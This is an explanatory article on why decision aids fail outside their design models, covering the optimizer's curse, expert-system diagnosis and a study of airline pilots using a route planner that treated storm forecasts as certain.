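# The brittleness of decision aids in situations outside their design model

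## What it means for a decision aid to be brittle

A decision aid is a computer program that recommends, criticises or forecasts for a person who makes the final decision. Airline dispatchers use such programs to choose routes, and weather services use them to predict where a storm will go. Each program works on a simplified version of its task, and it is brittle if the quality of its output drops sharply when a real situation falls outside that version. Engineers took the word from the study of materials, where glass is called brittle because it snaps without bending. A copper bar sags first, which gives people time to move away.

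The *design model* of a decision aid consists of the variables, rules and assumptions the program uses to represent its task. Designers can write it by hand, or a training procedure can extract it from data, in which case nobody may be able to list what it contains. A route planner's design model might include winds, fuel burn and the forecast positions of storms, but not how inaccurate forecasts tend to be. The *competence envelope* is the set of situations in which the aid performs acceptably by its users' standards. It overlaps with the set of situations the design model covers, but the two are not identical. An aid can perform well outside its design model if the missing variable happens not to matter, and it can perform badly inside it because of a programming error.

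*Graceful degradation*, the opposite of brittleness, is a gradual loss of quality that users can notice. A program's decline may be gradual or noticeable without being both. For example, quality can fall slowly while everything on the screen stays the same.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) lists four ways a program can become brittle. Designers may fail to foresee a scenario. They may knowingly use an oversimplified model because of cost, time or the limits of the technology. They may misjudge how the system will behave, or they may implement a sound design incorrectly. Testing and repair can, at least in principle, remove misjudged behaviour and implementation errors. Unforeseen scenarios and deliberate simplification are harder to remove, and the argument that brittleness is unavoidable rests on them. The usual safeguard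 is to leave the final decision to a person, which the same researchers tested with airline dispatchers and pilots.

### The argument that every aid must fail this way

The general argument is short enough to set out in steps.

1. An aid represents any situation by a finite list of features, each recorded to a finite precision.
2. Situations in the world differ in more respects than the list holds, so two situations that differ in reality can receive the same representation.
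3. Sometimes the best action turns on a difference that the list leaves out.
4. The aid computes its advice, and any confidence figure it attaches, from the representation alone.
5. So when two situations share a representation and call for different actions, the aid gives the same advice with the same confidence in both, and the advice is wrong in at least one of them.

Let $s$ and $t$ be two situations, $\phi$ the encoding that turns a situation into the aid's representation, and $f$ the procedure that turns a representation into advice. If $\phi(s) = \phi(t)$, then $f(\phi(s)) = f(\phi(t))$ for every possible $f$. Better rules, more computing time and a longer search improve only $f$, so the aid will still give the same advice in both situations unless a richer $\phi$ distinguishes them. A designer can fix this pair by adding the missing feature, but the same argument applies to any other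 pair that the longer list of features fails to distinguish.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is a claim about the task. An aid that recommends moves in noughts and crosses needs only the contents of nine squares and whose turn it is, because no other fact changes which move is best for a player who wants to win. For a task this closed, a finite list can hold every distinction that matters, and the argument goes no further than step 2. Flight planning and medicine are open tasks, though how open a given task is has to be found out case by case. The argument establishes that bad cases exist, but not whether they occur once a week or once a century.

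The argument is also limited to situations that look ordinary once the aid has encoded them. Some departures do show up in the encoding, such as a wind speed higher than any in the records, and a program can flag them by comparing each input with its records. Researchers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data on which a model was trained, and have built many detectors for them. A detector that uses only the encoding, however, cannot catch a case whose encoding is ordinary.

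People who write about brittleness tend to run three claims together:

- Departures from the design model are inevitable. The steps above support this for open tasks. A counterexample would be an aid for an open task whose designers could show that no omitted feature ever changes the best action.
- Failure is abrupt, so that quality collapses near the edge of the envelope instead of sliding. Nothing in the five steps implies this. Two situations with the same encoding may call for actions that differ a great deal or hardly at all.
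- Failure comes without warning. Steps 4 and 5 imply this for departures that leave no trace in the encoding. For departures that do leave a trace, it depends on whether the designers built a check and whether the check works.

An aid could bear out any of these claims and refute the others, so the evidence for each needs separate treatment.

### A gap between two storms

An invented example makes the difference between abruptness and silence easier to see. All its numbers are made up, apart from the arithmetic.

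A route planner sends an aircraft midway between two storm cells, with 10 nautical miles to the edge of each. The planner treats the forecast positions as certain. In reality the pair may shift together, to one side or the other, by a forecast error that follows a normal distribution with mean zero. If the pair shifts by more than 10 miles in either direction, the aircraft meets a cell. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ miles the chance of that is

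$$P = 2\left(1 - \Phi(10/\sigma)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. On a day when forecasts are good and $\sigma$ is 5 miles, 10 miles is two standard deviations and the chance is about 4.6%. On a day when $\sigma$ is 15 miles, the chance is about 50%. The planner gives the same route on both days, with the same assurance, because forecast error is not among its variables. The two days have one encoding.

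A detour adds 40 miles and passes 30 miles outside one of the cells. If the airline counts meeting a cell as equal to flying 400 extra miles, the expected penalties of the routes can be compared in miles.

| Standard deviation of the forecast error | Chance of meeting a cell in the gap | Expected cost of the gap | Expected cost of the detour | Planner's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 4.6% | 18 | 40 | gap |
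| 7.5 miles | 18% | 73 | 40 | gap |
| 10 miles | 32% | 127 | 41 | gap |
| 15 miles | 50% | 202 | 49 | gap |

The risk rises gradually down the table, and the last column never changes. The gap stops being the better choice when the standard deviation passes roughly 6 miles. An evaluator who marks each recommendation right or wrong would find the planner always right below that point and always wrong above it. An evaluator who counts the miles lost by following the planner would find a loss that starts at zero and grows smoothly to about 150. The planner therefore fails abruptly by one measure and gradually by the other, so a report that an aid "collapsed" means little unless the reader knows how the evaluator scored it.

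By either measure, the dispatcher gets no warning. Dispatchers would also learn slowly from experience, because even on the worst days in the table about half the flights go through the gap without an encounter, and on the best days a dispatcher would see about one encounter in 22 flights.

A designer who knows about forecast error can easily repair the planner in this example by adding that error to the model. But the improved planner would still assume that the two cells move together and keep their size, which would matter on an afternoon when both are growing.

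### Woods's general theory

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, makes the strongest and most general claim that brittleness is inevitable, applying it to organisations and organisms as well as machines. His *theory of graceful extensibility* (2018) consists of ten "proto-theorems" that he derives from two assumptions: resources are always finite, and change continues. Finite resources limit the range of conditions any system can handle, and continuing change sooner or later produces an event outside that range. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls such events "model surprise" and distinguishes them from events that are merely improbable. A dam's builders may have planned for a very rare flood but not for a fairly common event that nobody thought of.

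Graceful extensibility is the capacity of a system to stretch at its boundary by bringing in new resources, responses and relationships. Woods's example is a hospital emergency department that has to reorganise how it works after a mass-casualty event. Unlike graceful degradation, extensibility is for threats that the designers did not understand. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he counts "a gracefully degrading mode" as part of robustness, meaning the ability to withstand a threat that the designers already understand.

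The theory supports the three claims to very different degrees. It directly supports inevitability, provided that the task keeps changing. Its account of abruptness is much more cautious than the word "brittle" suggests. Woods writes that a boundary can be crisp or blurred, and he treats brittleness as a matter of degree. On warnings, he holds that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. One reason he gives is that staff anticipate trouble and fill the gaps, so performance holds up and the organisation credits the design.

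If users compensate for a decision aid's brittleness, a long record of few failures is weak evidence that the aid is sound, because the record reflects the aid and its users together. The theory is also hard to test by counting failures in the field, because a low count could mean either that the aid is sound or that its users are compensating. Testing it requires running the aid without those users, in situations chosen to lie outside its design model. Woods's evidence comes mostly from case studies of hospitals, military history, digital infrastructure and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which do not supply error rates for programs running without people. A fixed program cannot adapt beyond its design, so any extensibility in a cockpit or dispatch office comes from the people there and from what the program displays to them.

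### The optimizer's curse

Many decision aids generate a large number of candidate plans, score each one with the design model, and recommend the plan with the best score. This kind of search makes errors in the model worse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that when a person picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so choosing the highest estimate tends to favor overestimated options.

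If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Someone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that much. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own paper gives new figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the paper had printed 0.22) and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. With a spacing of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

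The statistician Andrew Gelman, who reached similar results independently and published them a year later, stresses that the optimizer's curse distorts the estimate but need not make the choice wrong. A naive estimate of the chosen option's value will be "overly optimistic" (Gelman 2026, *The optimizer's curse*), but if the errors are equal on every option, taking the top score may still be the best anyone can do. The user is then wrong only about how good the plan is, which matters for warnings because a high score reassures people.

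A decision aid makes worse choices when its scoring errors are larger for some plans than for others, as they usually are. It scores plans close to what its designers had in mind accurately, but its scores for strange plans can be far off. Suppose, in another invented case, that a familiar plan is worth 1 and the aid scores it exactly, while a strange plan is worth 0 and its score has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The strange plan outscores the familiar one about 31% of the time, and when it does, its score averages about 2.3. The aid therefore gives its recommendation a higher score when it is wrong than when it is right. A search that covers more strange plans gives this more chances to happen, so a stronger search can push the aid's recommendations towards the edge of its competence envelope.

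The more candidates a decision aid compares, the more it tends to overrate the one it chooses. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies robot planners that use a world model, a learned program that predicts what a camera will see after each action. If $N$ candidates differ little in reality and their scores have independent normal errors of size $\sigma$, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. That is about $3\sigma$ for 100 candidates and $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000, the number that one of the paper's standard planners evaluates for a plan. Because the overestimate grows slowly with $N$, the size of the errors matters more than the number of candidates.

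Their experiments fit this picture only in part. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the planner's score separated successes from failures very well when they applied it to actual outcomes, ranking a random success above a random failure 94% of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions, the figure was 54%, close to chance. Averaging stored demonstrations without using the model solved 127 of 168 new tasks there, while using the model to choose among them solved at most 87. On a block-pushing task, the planner failed instead because it had not tried a good enough plan. In 17 of 20 failures, the score ranked a known solution above every candidate the researchers had recorded. The curse therefore does harm when prediction errors are large compared with the real differences between plans, and an unsuccessful search does not prove that the curse is at work.

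Learned models are usually tested on examples held back from training, but this test can miss brittleness entirely. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained scoring models on people's preferences between pairs of robot movements, then let a planner search against the scores in simulation. Harder search cut the true quality of the result by up to 76%, while the scorers' accuracy on held-back preferences stayed between 0.75 and 0.97. That accuracy measures the scorer on typical movements, but the planner's search leads to untypical ones. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, using a scorer trained on 300 human judgements, the gentlest search succeeded in all 20 runs and harder search in none. Training on 2,000 synthetic labels instead made harder search safe on the drawer task, but it still ruined the result on a second task, sliding a plate.

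The same gap appears in decisions about people. Governments have used statistical models to match refugees to the cities where they are most likely to find work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built a simulated version in which no assignment could do better than chance. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new assignments, still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. The paper shows that this bias persists even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated (its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies), and even when researchers use separate data to choose the policy and to judge it. Real programmes can still produce gains, and the team behind one of the published estimates has since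 established gains by a method that needs no such model, but the model's own forecast was never good evidence for them.

Smith and Winkler propose a remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism": pull each estimate back towards a prior expectation, and pull harder where the estimate is less reliable. In the simplest version, with a prior mean $\mu$ and prior variance $\tau^2$, an estimate $y$ with error variance $\sigma^2$ becomes

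$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(y - \mu).$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, the strange plan's typical winning score shrinks from 2.3 to about 0.5, the familiar plan's score stays at 1, and the chance of choosing wrongly drops from 31% to under 1%. But the formula needs $\sigma$, the size of the error, which nobody has measured outside the design model. If the designers believed the strange plan's error was 0.5 when it was really 2, the chance of choosing wrongly would drop only to about 27%.

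Brittleness can sometimes be measured. Bakshi and Bose used a simulator to supply true rankings for 100 pairs of their planner's own candidate plans, estimated from these how much the scorer's errors varied across the candidates, and limited the strength of the search accordingly. This was the safest fix they tried. It kept 86–94% of the quality of the cautious policy the planner started from, but gave up some gains where harder search would have helped. On a working robot, a person would have to supply the rankings, and the method cannot detect a bias that the scorer shares with that person.

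## An expert system for finding faults in equipment

Brittleness is easy to see in the expert systems of the 1980s because people wrote the systems' design models out as rules. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then statements. A repair rule might be "if the motor does not turn and its fuse is intact, suspect the relay." The program's inference engine finds the rules whose conditions match the known facts, adds their conclusions to those facts, and repeats until it reaches a diagnosis. When a promising rule depends on a missing fact, the program asks the user for it. A session is therefore mostly questions and ends in a recommendation, often with a number for how strongly the rules support it.

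The rules record what experts have seen happen, usually without the reason. The MIT computer scientist Randall Davis, in *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, gives the example of a rule that a college student with fatigue, fever and a sore throat is likely to have mononucleosis. A program can use that rule even if nobody can explain the physiology, which made the method attractive in fields without a good theory. But Davis observes, without giving measurements, that the performance of the programs of the time "can degrade quite sharply with even small variations in problem character". A rule gives a conclusion but no grounds for it, so the program has nothing to work with when a case almost fits. A rule with exact conditions either applies or does not, which gives a mechanism for abrupt failure that the general argument for brittleness lacks.

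One defence against brittleness was to choose the task carefully. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the "unrealistic expectations" surrounding the technology with the results of actual projects, and proposed guidelines for picking suitable applications. A well-chosen application keeps the program within its competence as long as users' problems remain the kind the designers expected.

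### Technicians in the program's dialogue

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who diagnosed faults in a device with the help of an expert system. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes this way of working. The program controls the diagnosis and presents the questions, and the person takes the readings and enters them. Designers assume that the system can solve the problem by itself if it receives correct data. People who want to reason about the fault do so in parallel, outside the dialogue with the program.

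According to the review, the study found this arrangement "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". Woods and colleagues write that a sturdier arrangement would have to cope with novel situations, special local conditions, people's mistakes in following the instructions, and bugs in the program itself. They give no failure rate. The result is evidence that the arrangement breaks down when a job departs from the plan, but it does not show how often jobs do so.

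In a question-and-answer system, the technician does part of the work of encoding the situation by deciding what a question means and where to put the probe. Mistakes in following instructions are therefore a source of failure that the general argument for brittleness leaves out, because it treats encoding as the program's work. If the program asks for the voltage at one terminal and the technician measures the terminal beside it, every later step rests on a false reading, even if the rules are correct and cover the fault. The program will detect the mistake only if a later answer conflicts with the false one and the designers wrote a check for conflicts.

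Paper instructions fail in similar ways, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from following a fixed sequence rather than from the computer. Woods and colleagues describe studies of nuclear power plant operators using written procedures in simulated and real accidents. Some operators kept following the rules after circumstances had changed. Others saw that the rules no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for example by missing a side effect. In a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman, people assembling an electrical circuit made more errors with only a list of steps than with instructions that also explained how the circuit was built and what its parts did.

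The technician also remains responsible for the result while the program controls how the diagnosis proceeds. Woods and colleagues call this a double bind. With hindsight, people will blame technicians for rejecting good advice, for following bad advice, and for rightly distrusting the advice but then failing to find the fault themselves. At one nuclear plant, where managers demanded word-for-word compliance with procedures, the sociologist Larry Hirschhorn found that workers had developed a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". In Woods's account of brittleness, staff use workarounds like these to make a weak design look sound.

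### The user as a filter

Two years before the technician study, Woods analysed the role this kind of design leaves to people in his paper *Cognitive Technologies*. He considered a hypothetical computer consultant that its builders judge by whether its answers are "usually" correct. Its user gathers data for the program and filters out its bad solutions. Woods pointed out that very little was known about how well people do this filtering or how much expertise they need for it.

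Some designers instead treated users' rejection of good advice as a problem of acceptance. Woods quotes a proposal to let physicians enter facts they think important even if the program doesn't use them. That would make brittleness harder to see, because a physician who enters an unusual fact will reasonably assume that the advice takes it into account.

Woods borrowed a model of filtering from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Its first parameter, *sensitivity*, measures how well a person can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its second, the *response criterion*, measures how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the harms and benefits of each outcome. Training or a better display might raise sensitivity, but changing the criterion only trades incorrect acceptances against incorrect rejections.

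An invented example shows how hard the filtering job is. Suppose 2% of a program's advice is bad, and the user catches 80% of the bad advice but also rejects 10% of the good. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 20 are bad and the user rejects 16 of them. The user also rejects 98 of the 980 good ones. The share of rejections that are right is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.016}{0.114} \approx 14\%.$$

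This user is quite perceptive but is still wrong six times out of seven when they reject advice, because good advice is 49 times as common as bad.

A user who rejects advice less readily is right more often when rejecting it, but accepts more bad advice. Let the user's suspicion be normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for good advice and $d$ for bad, and let the user reject advice when suspicion exceeds a criterion $k$. The user in the example has $d = 2.12$ and $k = 1.28$. The table keeps $d$ fixed and varies $k$. Its last column shows how many times worse accepting bad advice must be than rejecting good advice for that criterion to be the best choice.

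| Criterion $k$ | Good advice rejected (of 980) | Bad advice caught (of 20) | Share of rejections that are right | Cost ratio that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 302 | 19 | 6% | 160 |
| 1.28 | 98 | 16 | 14% | 31 |
| 2.0 | 22 | 11 | 33% | 7 |
| 2.42 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 3 |

For half the rejections to be right, the user must accept 12 of the 20 bad recommendations. Rejecting wrongly six times out of seven can be sensible if following bad advice does enough harm, but users who see only that their rejections are usually wrong may stop rejecting advice. Woods expected the double bind to push people into rejecting every recommendation or accepting every one. In either case, the user's ability to tell good advice from bad no longer affects the outcome.

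A user who catches bad advice must also find the right answer. The program alone makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. The user in the example lets 4 of these through and takes over 114 cases. If all errors count equally, the pair does better than the program alone only when the user solves at least 86% of those 114. Woods says more generally that such a pair may perform no better than the machine alone, and sometimes worse. He also asks how users will keep the skill they need to filter the program's advice when the program does the diagnosing.

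Woods proposed designing the person and the computer as one system in which the computer informs the user's reasoning. One of his examples is the critiquing system, which comments on the user's plan instead of first offering its own. His evidence came partly from studies of human advisers. Alty and Coombs had observed people seeking help with a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought, and announced a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the one the person had. In the better sessions, both parties controlled the conversation and worked out together what the problem was. These were conversations between people, so they support Woods's proposal only by analogy.

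### Davis's contradiction test

A program can take over part of the filtering if readings can contradict its design model. Davis developed such a program for digital circuits, described in *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* (Davis, 1983). It uses a description of how the circuit should work instead of rules about symptoms. The functional part of the description shows which parts feed which, and the physical part shows which chip pins lie side by side. Simulation rules predict each part's output from its inputs. Inference rules work backwards. For example, if an OR gate gives 0, both of its inputs must have been 0. Where a measurement differs from the prediction, the program works back through the circuit and lists every part whose failure could have caused the difference.

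His example is a faulty circuit for adding two six-bit numbers. It has six units called slices, one for each binary digit, numbered from 0. The program starts by assuming that only one part is broken and that the wiring matches the schematic.

1. Adding 21 and 19 gives 36 instead of 40. Three parts could explain this if they failed: slice 1, slice 2 and A2, an input wire of slice 2.
2. Adding 1 and 19 gives 4 instead of 20. Only slice 4 or its input wire B4 could explain this.
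3. No part is on both lists, so no single broken part can explain both results. At least one assumption must be false.
4. The program gives up the assumption that the schematic is accurate and allows one extra connection, a *bridge*, such as a splash of solder between neighbouring pins. In this type of chip, a bridge pulls both wires to 0 if either should be 0. The program therefore looks for two points, one implicated by each test, that take turns: in each test one gives a wrong 0 while the other correctly gives 0.
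5. Two pairs fit this pattern, but the physical description shows that their pins are not adjacent. A more detailed description of the slices yields four more pairs, and two of these do join neighbouring pins.
6. Two further tests decide between them. Adding 0 and 4 rules out one bridge. Adding 4 and 0 gives 0, which confirms the other, between A2 and a wire inside slice 4.

Davis chose the tests by hand, and the program did the rest. The contradiction in step 3 is a kind of warning that ordinary expert systems lacked. It shows that the design model is wrong, even though nobody had foreseen this particular fault. To find the fault, however, Davis did have to foresee bridges as a class.

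Davis arranged the assumptions in layers to avoid two problems. A program that considers every way in which parts can affect each other has to treat every part as a possible cause, since heat or stray connections could link almost any two. A program that leaves out one of these ways can never diagnose the faults that depend on it. So the program starts with the strictest assumptions and relaxes them one at a time. After bridges, Davis suggested allowing for inputs that act as outputs, then several faults at once, timing errors, assembly errors, and finally errors in the design itself. This only works if the assumptions are written down where the program can withdraw them, as Davis, Shrobe and colleagues had already argued in *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function* (1982). Robotics researchers applied a related idea by having a robot check a plan's assumptions while carrying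 it out.

The test cannot detect a wrong model that fits the readings. After the first sum, the program had three suspects and no contradiction, and a technician who stopped there might well have replaced a sound part. Each assumption the program relaxes lets a wrong model fit more readings, and a model that lets any number of parts fail in any way fits whatever the circuit does. The warning therefore depends on strict assumptions that the program may later have to abandon.

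The method also requires somebody to know how the device is built. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, considered the problem largely solved for simple devices whose behaviour does not change over time. They saw remaining difficulties with devices that are complicated or whose behaviour does change, and with components that fail in ways the programs do not hypothesise.

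### Would more knowledge cure brittleness?

Davis's test reveals a broken assumption, while the AI researcher Douglas Lenat hoped to remove a cause of such failures. His Cyc project, which began in 1984, aimed to record by hand the everyday knowledge that people share and programs lack. Lenat and two colleagues presented it in a 1986 article as a way to overcome brittleness.

Davis cited the article and agreed that missing common sense was part of the trouble. He gave the example of a medical rule for patients between 17 and 21 years old. A program that takes the rule literally will not apply it to a patient aged 16 years and 11 months. People know that the body does not change suddenly on a birthday, so they would still consider the rule relevant. They also know that a tax deadline is strict, so a return posted a day after it is late. Each such fact is easy to add to a program, but it is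 hard to find and represent the enormous number of them that people use without effort.

In the age example, the program already has the patient's age but its rule mishandles it, so more knowledge can repair the fault. Common knowledge also helps when it prompts a program to ask about something its rules ignore, but it cannot supply a particular fact that nobody recorded. Davis describes a space shuttle crew's first attempt to attach to the Solar Max satellite, which failed because someone had added hardware near the attachment point without documenting it. A program with all of an adult's everyday knowledge would have had the same wrong picture of the satellite.

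Davis also held, in line with the general argument, that no model can be complete, because makers who simplify nothing "drown in detail". If brittleness comes mainly from missing common knowledge, as in Lenat's view, most failures should involve facts that any adult could have supplied. If it comes from simplification, as in Davis's, many should involve local facts like the extra hardware on Solar Max. Researchers could test this by running the same expert system with and without added common knowledge on cases outside its rules, then sorting the remaining failures by the kind of fact that was missing.

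### The fragility of human experts

Lenat's hope, like much criticism of expert systems, relies on a contrast with people that is less clear than it looks. Davis wrote that human performance seems to degrade gracefully as problems become harder, and wanted researchers to find out why. In *Performance =/= Behavior*, Huguenard, Prietula and Lerch (1989) gave three professional schedulers from a factory, with six to 20 years of experience, a simplified version of their own job. The schedulers and six students, who had only a short tutorial, rearranged magnetic cards on a board to reschedule jobs on three machines after a breakdown or a late delivery.

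On the first task, an easy one in which a machine had to shut down for part of the schedule, the experts took 1.04 minutes on average and the students 3.63. The experts were not significantly faster on the other three tasks analysed, and their schedules were not significantly better on any of the four. On a difficult postponement, the experts took 15.5 minutes and the students 17.2. All three experts began with the same sound strategy and carried it out in under three minutes, but they then spent 6 to 24 minutes repairing the conflicts it created.

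The expert with 20 years of experience had the most trouble. He kept proposing to adjust the length of a production run, which is normal in the factory but impossible with cards of fixed size. He treated two cards as different parts when they represented one part split in two, and he obeyed factory constraints that the researchers had removed. His knowledge was intact but suited a slightly different task, a problem a rule base would also have.

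The study had only three experts and six students, so the lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the groups were equal. On the difficult task, two of the three expert schedules were workable, compared with two of the six student schedules. The researchers also did not time the experts on their unmodified job, so the size of the decline is an inference. The result agrees with earlier studies, however. Huguenard and colleagues cite work by Adelson in which novice programmers outperformed experts on some tasks that depended on surface details of a program, because the experts remembered only its general structure.

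The scheduler noticed that he was having difficulty, which an expert system would not have done. Thinking aloud, as the researchers had asked, he said of the split part, "I really have trouble with that!" He also said that he did not know how to accommodate an adjustment "with these rules". His performance fell, but anyone listening would have known to discount his answer.

But experts do not always heed the warnings they get. Davis recounts the failure of a fuel cell on the second space shuttle flight. Before launch, the meters that checked the cells' water for contamination read high, and engineers treated this as a familiar anomaly. When the gas flow meters also read high, they blamed the sensors. They accepted that a cell was failing only after its output had dropped. Once the crew had shut it down, engineers worked out from their understanding of the cell that gas could now leak from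 one side to the other and explode, a danger nobody had foreseen. The crew restarted the cell with its supply valves closed to use up the remaining gas. An inspection after the flight showed that a small particle had blocked the nozzle that removed water from the cell, and that the contamination meter had been reading correctly from the start.

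## A flight planner that treated forecasts as certain

Woods described the user of an expert system as a filter for bad advice, but added that researchers knew very little about how well people filter it out. A few years later, a group at Ohio State University tested this with 30 airline pilots. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes how the pilots used a computerised route planner, whose weak point the group understood exactly, to solve four problems. The group chose one of the problems because the planner's answer to it was poor. The study was part of Charles Layton's doctoral dissertation, and Woods sat on the committee.

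### Rerouting an aircraft in flight

Before take-off, an airline draws up a flight plan that sets the altitudes, speeds and route. The route follows jet routes, the fixed airways that join named points on the map. Crews rarely fly the plan exactly, because storms grow across the path, headwinds strengthen, airports close and passengers fall ill. The crew, the airline's dispatchers and the air traffic controllers then have to settle on a new plan while the aircraft burns fuel. They weigh safety, fuel, punctuality and comfort against one another. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that it is not clear exactly how people make these trade-offs.

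Smith, Layton and McCoy report in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that the group based the design of its program, the Flight Planning Testbed, on observations of five airline crews in a simulator. The version the pilots used ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens and reproduced the speeds and fuel use of a Boeing 757. One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, up to four possible routes, and layers of weather that the pilot could switch on, such as fronts, clouds, radar echoes and winds. The other showed a leg-by-leg log of one route, including the worst turbulence on each leg, and the total time, fuel and distance for all the routes. Weather information was available for only two times, the present and one hour ahead.

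A pilot could sketch a route by clicking points on the map, and the program worked out the altitudes and speeds that would burn the least fuel, given the winds. From the start, the design relied on the pilot to screen the program's suggestions. Smith, Layton and McCoy (1990), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, remark that a pilot might notice that the computer's "optimal" altitudes led through unacceptable turbulence, and could then change them.

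The program could also find a route by itself. The user set a destination and maximum levels of turbulence and precipitation, and the program searched the jet routes for the shortest path within those limits. If no path met them, it displayed a message. It showed other warnings in a notification window, such as that the aircraft would run out of fuel before it arrived.

The planner's search treated the forecast as certain. Its design model had no variable for forecast error, and users could not set how far a route should stay from a storm. The search also did not account for passengers' connections, and it could not propose the direct off-airway routes that controllers often allow.

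The designers knew they were leaving out forecast error. In the longer account, they say that a proper description of the problem "needs to include measures of uncertainty about weather forecasts". Smith and McCoy (1991) explain in another report, *Enroute Flight Planning*, that a designer may not know how to make a computer reason about uncertain forecasts. An earlier team had proposed a flight replanner with a separate module for uncertainties, but it existed only as a paper mock-up. The planner's brittleness to forecast error therefore came from deliberate simplification.

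### Thirty pilots and three versions

The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. The researchers assigned ten of them at random to each version of the program:

- *Sketching only.* Pilots drew every route themselves, and the computer filled in the altitudes, times and fuel.
- *Suggestions on request.* Pilots could sketch, and could also set limits on the weather and ask the computer for a route.
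- *Automatic suggestion.* The computer displayed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. It worked out this route for no turbulence and no precipitation. Pilots could still sketch, or change the limits and ask again.

Each session lasted three hours, half of it training. The pilots all worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. In the automatic version, the experimenter also told the pilot which weather limits had produced the suggested route, and that he could accept it, keep the original or develop his own. The experimenter's script left out the computer's assumption that the forecast was exact.

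The four cases were flights from Portland to Northbrook (near Chicago), Oakland to Joliet, Cheyenne to San Antonio, and Albuquerque to New Orleans. Each case began a few minutes after take-off, with storms on the planned route.

| Flight | What the pilots chose | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland–Northbrook | the computer's route close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
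| Oakland–Joliet | a slower detour into headwinds | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cheyenne–San Antonio | the poor route between two storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque–New Orleans | the shorter route, on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

On the Portland flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storms, and Layton and colleagues consider all the routes they chose reasonable. Six of the ten who sketched their routes stayed farther north than the computer's route, and several talked about what would happen if the storm moved or grew. The researchers attribute this to how the pilots viewed the route on the screen. A pilot who draws a route one leg at a time has to zoom in where the path can either turn towards the destination or keep going, and in that view the turn clearly runs close to the forecast storm. Pilots who had a finished route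 mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed to clear the weather comfortably.

The researchers had not expected this. Before the experiment, they had predicted that a suggestion would make pilots think less about errors in the forecast, but they had not noticed that the prediction applied to the Portland flight, a case they had written themselves. They admit that they, like their pilots, had overlooked a consequence of forecast error.

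### Cheyenne to San Antonio

On the third flight, scattered thunderstorms covered a large area, in a pattern the researchers took from real weather records. The storm tops ranged from 28,000 to 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. A pilot could go around the storms to the east or the west, but both routes had problems.

With its default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the planner proposed the eastern route, which ran between two large, severe storm cells near Wichita Falls, Texas, and very close to where an intense cell was forecast. Summer storms in Texas are very changeable, and the two cells could have merged before the aircraft reached the gap. According to Smith and colleagues' longer account, the forecast showed storm cells merging as well as drifting north. The planner still proposed the route, so the gap must still have been open in the data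 it searched.

The default limits led to the riskier route, although they sound like the most cautious a pilot could set. Under these limits, forecast light rain ruled out a leg just as a severe storm did, but a leg just outside a severe storm was as acceptable as one under a clear sky. The limits therefore excluded the western route, which crossed some light weather, and allowed the route through the gap between the storms, where the forecast showed no weather.

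When a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the planner switched to the western route. The eastern route was still allowed, and the planner always took the shortest allowed path, so the western route must have been shorter. By requiring perfect weather, the default setting led to a longer flight and a greater risk of meeting a storm.

The forecast was also weaker than its place on the screen suggested. Wichita Falls is more than 500 nautical miles from Cheyenne, over an hour's flight in a 757, so the aircraft would have reached the gap after the one-hour forecast had run out. The same problem arises in the invented storm gap example described earlier.

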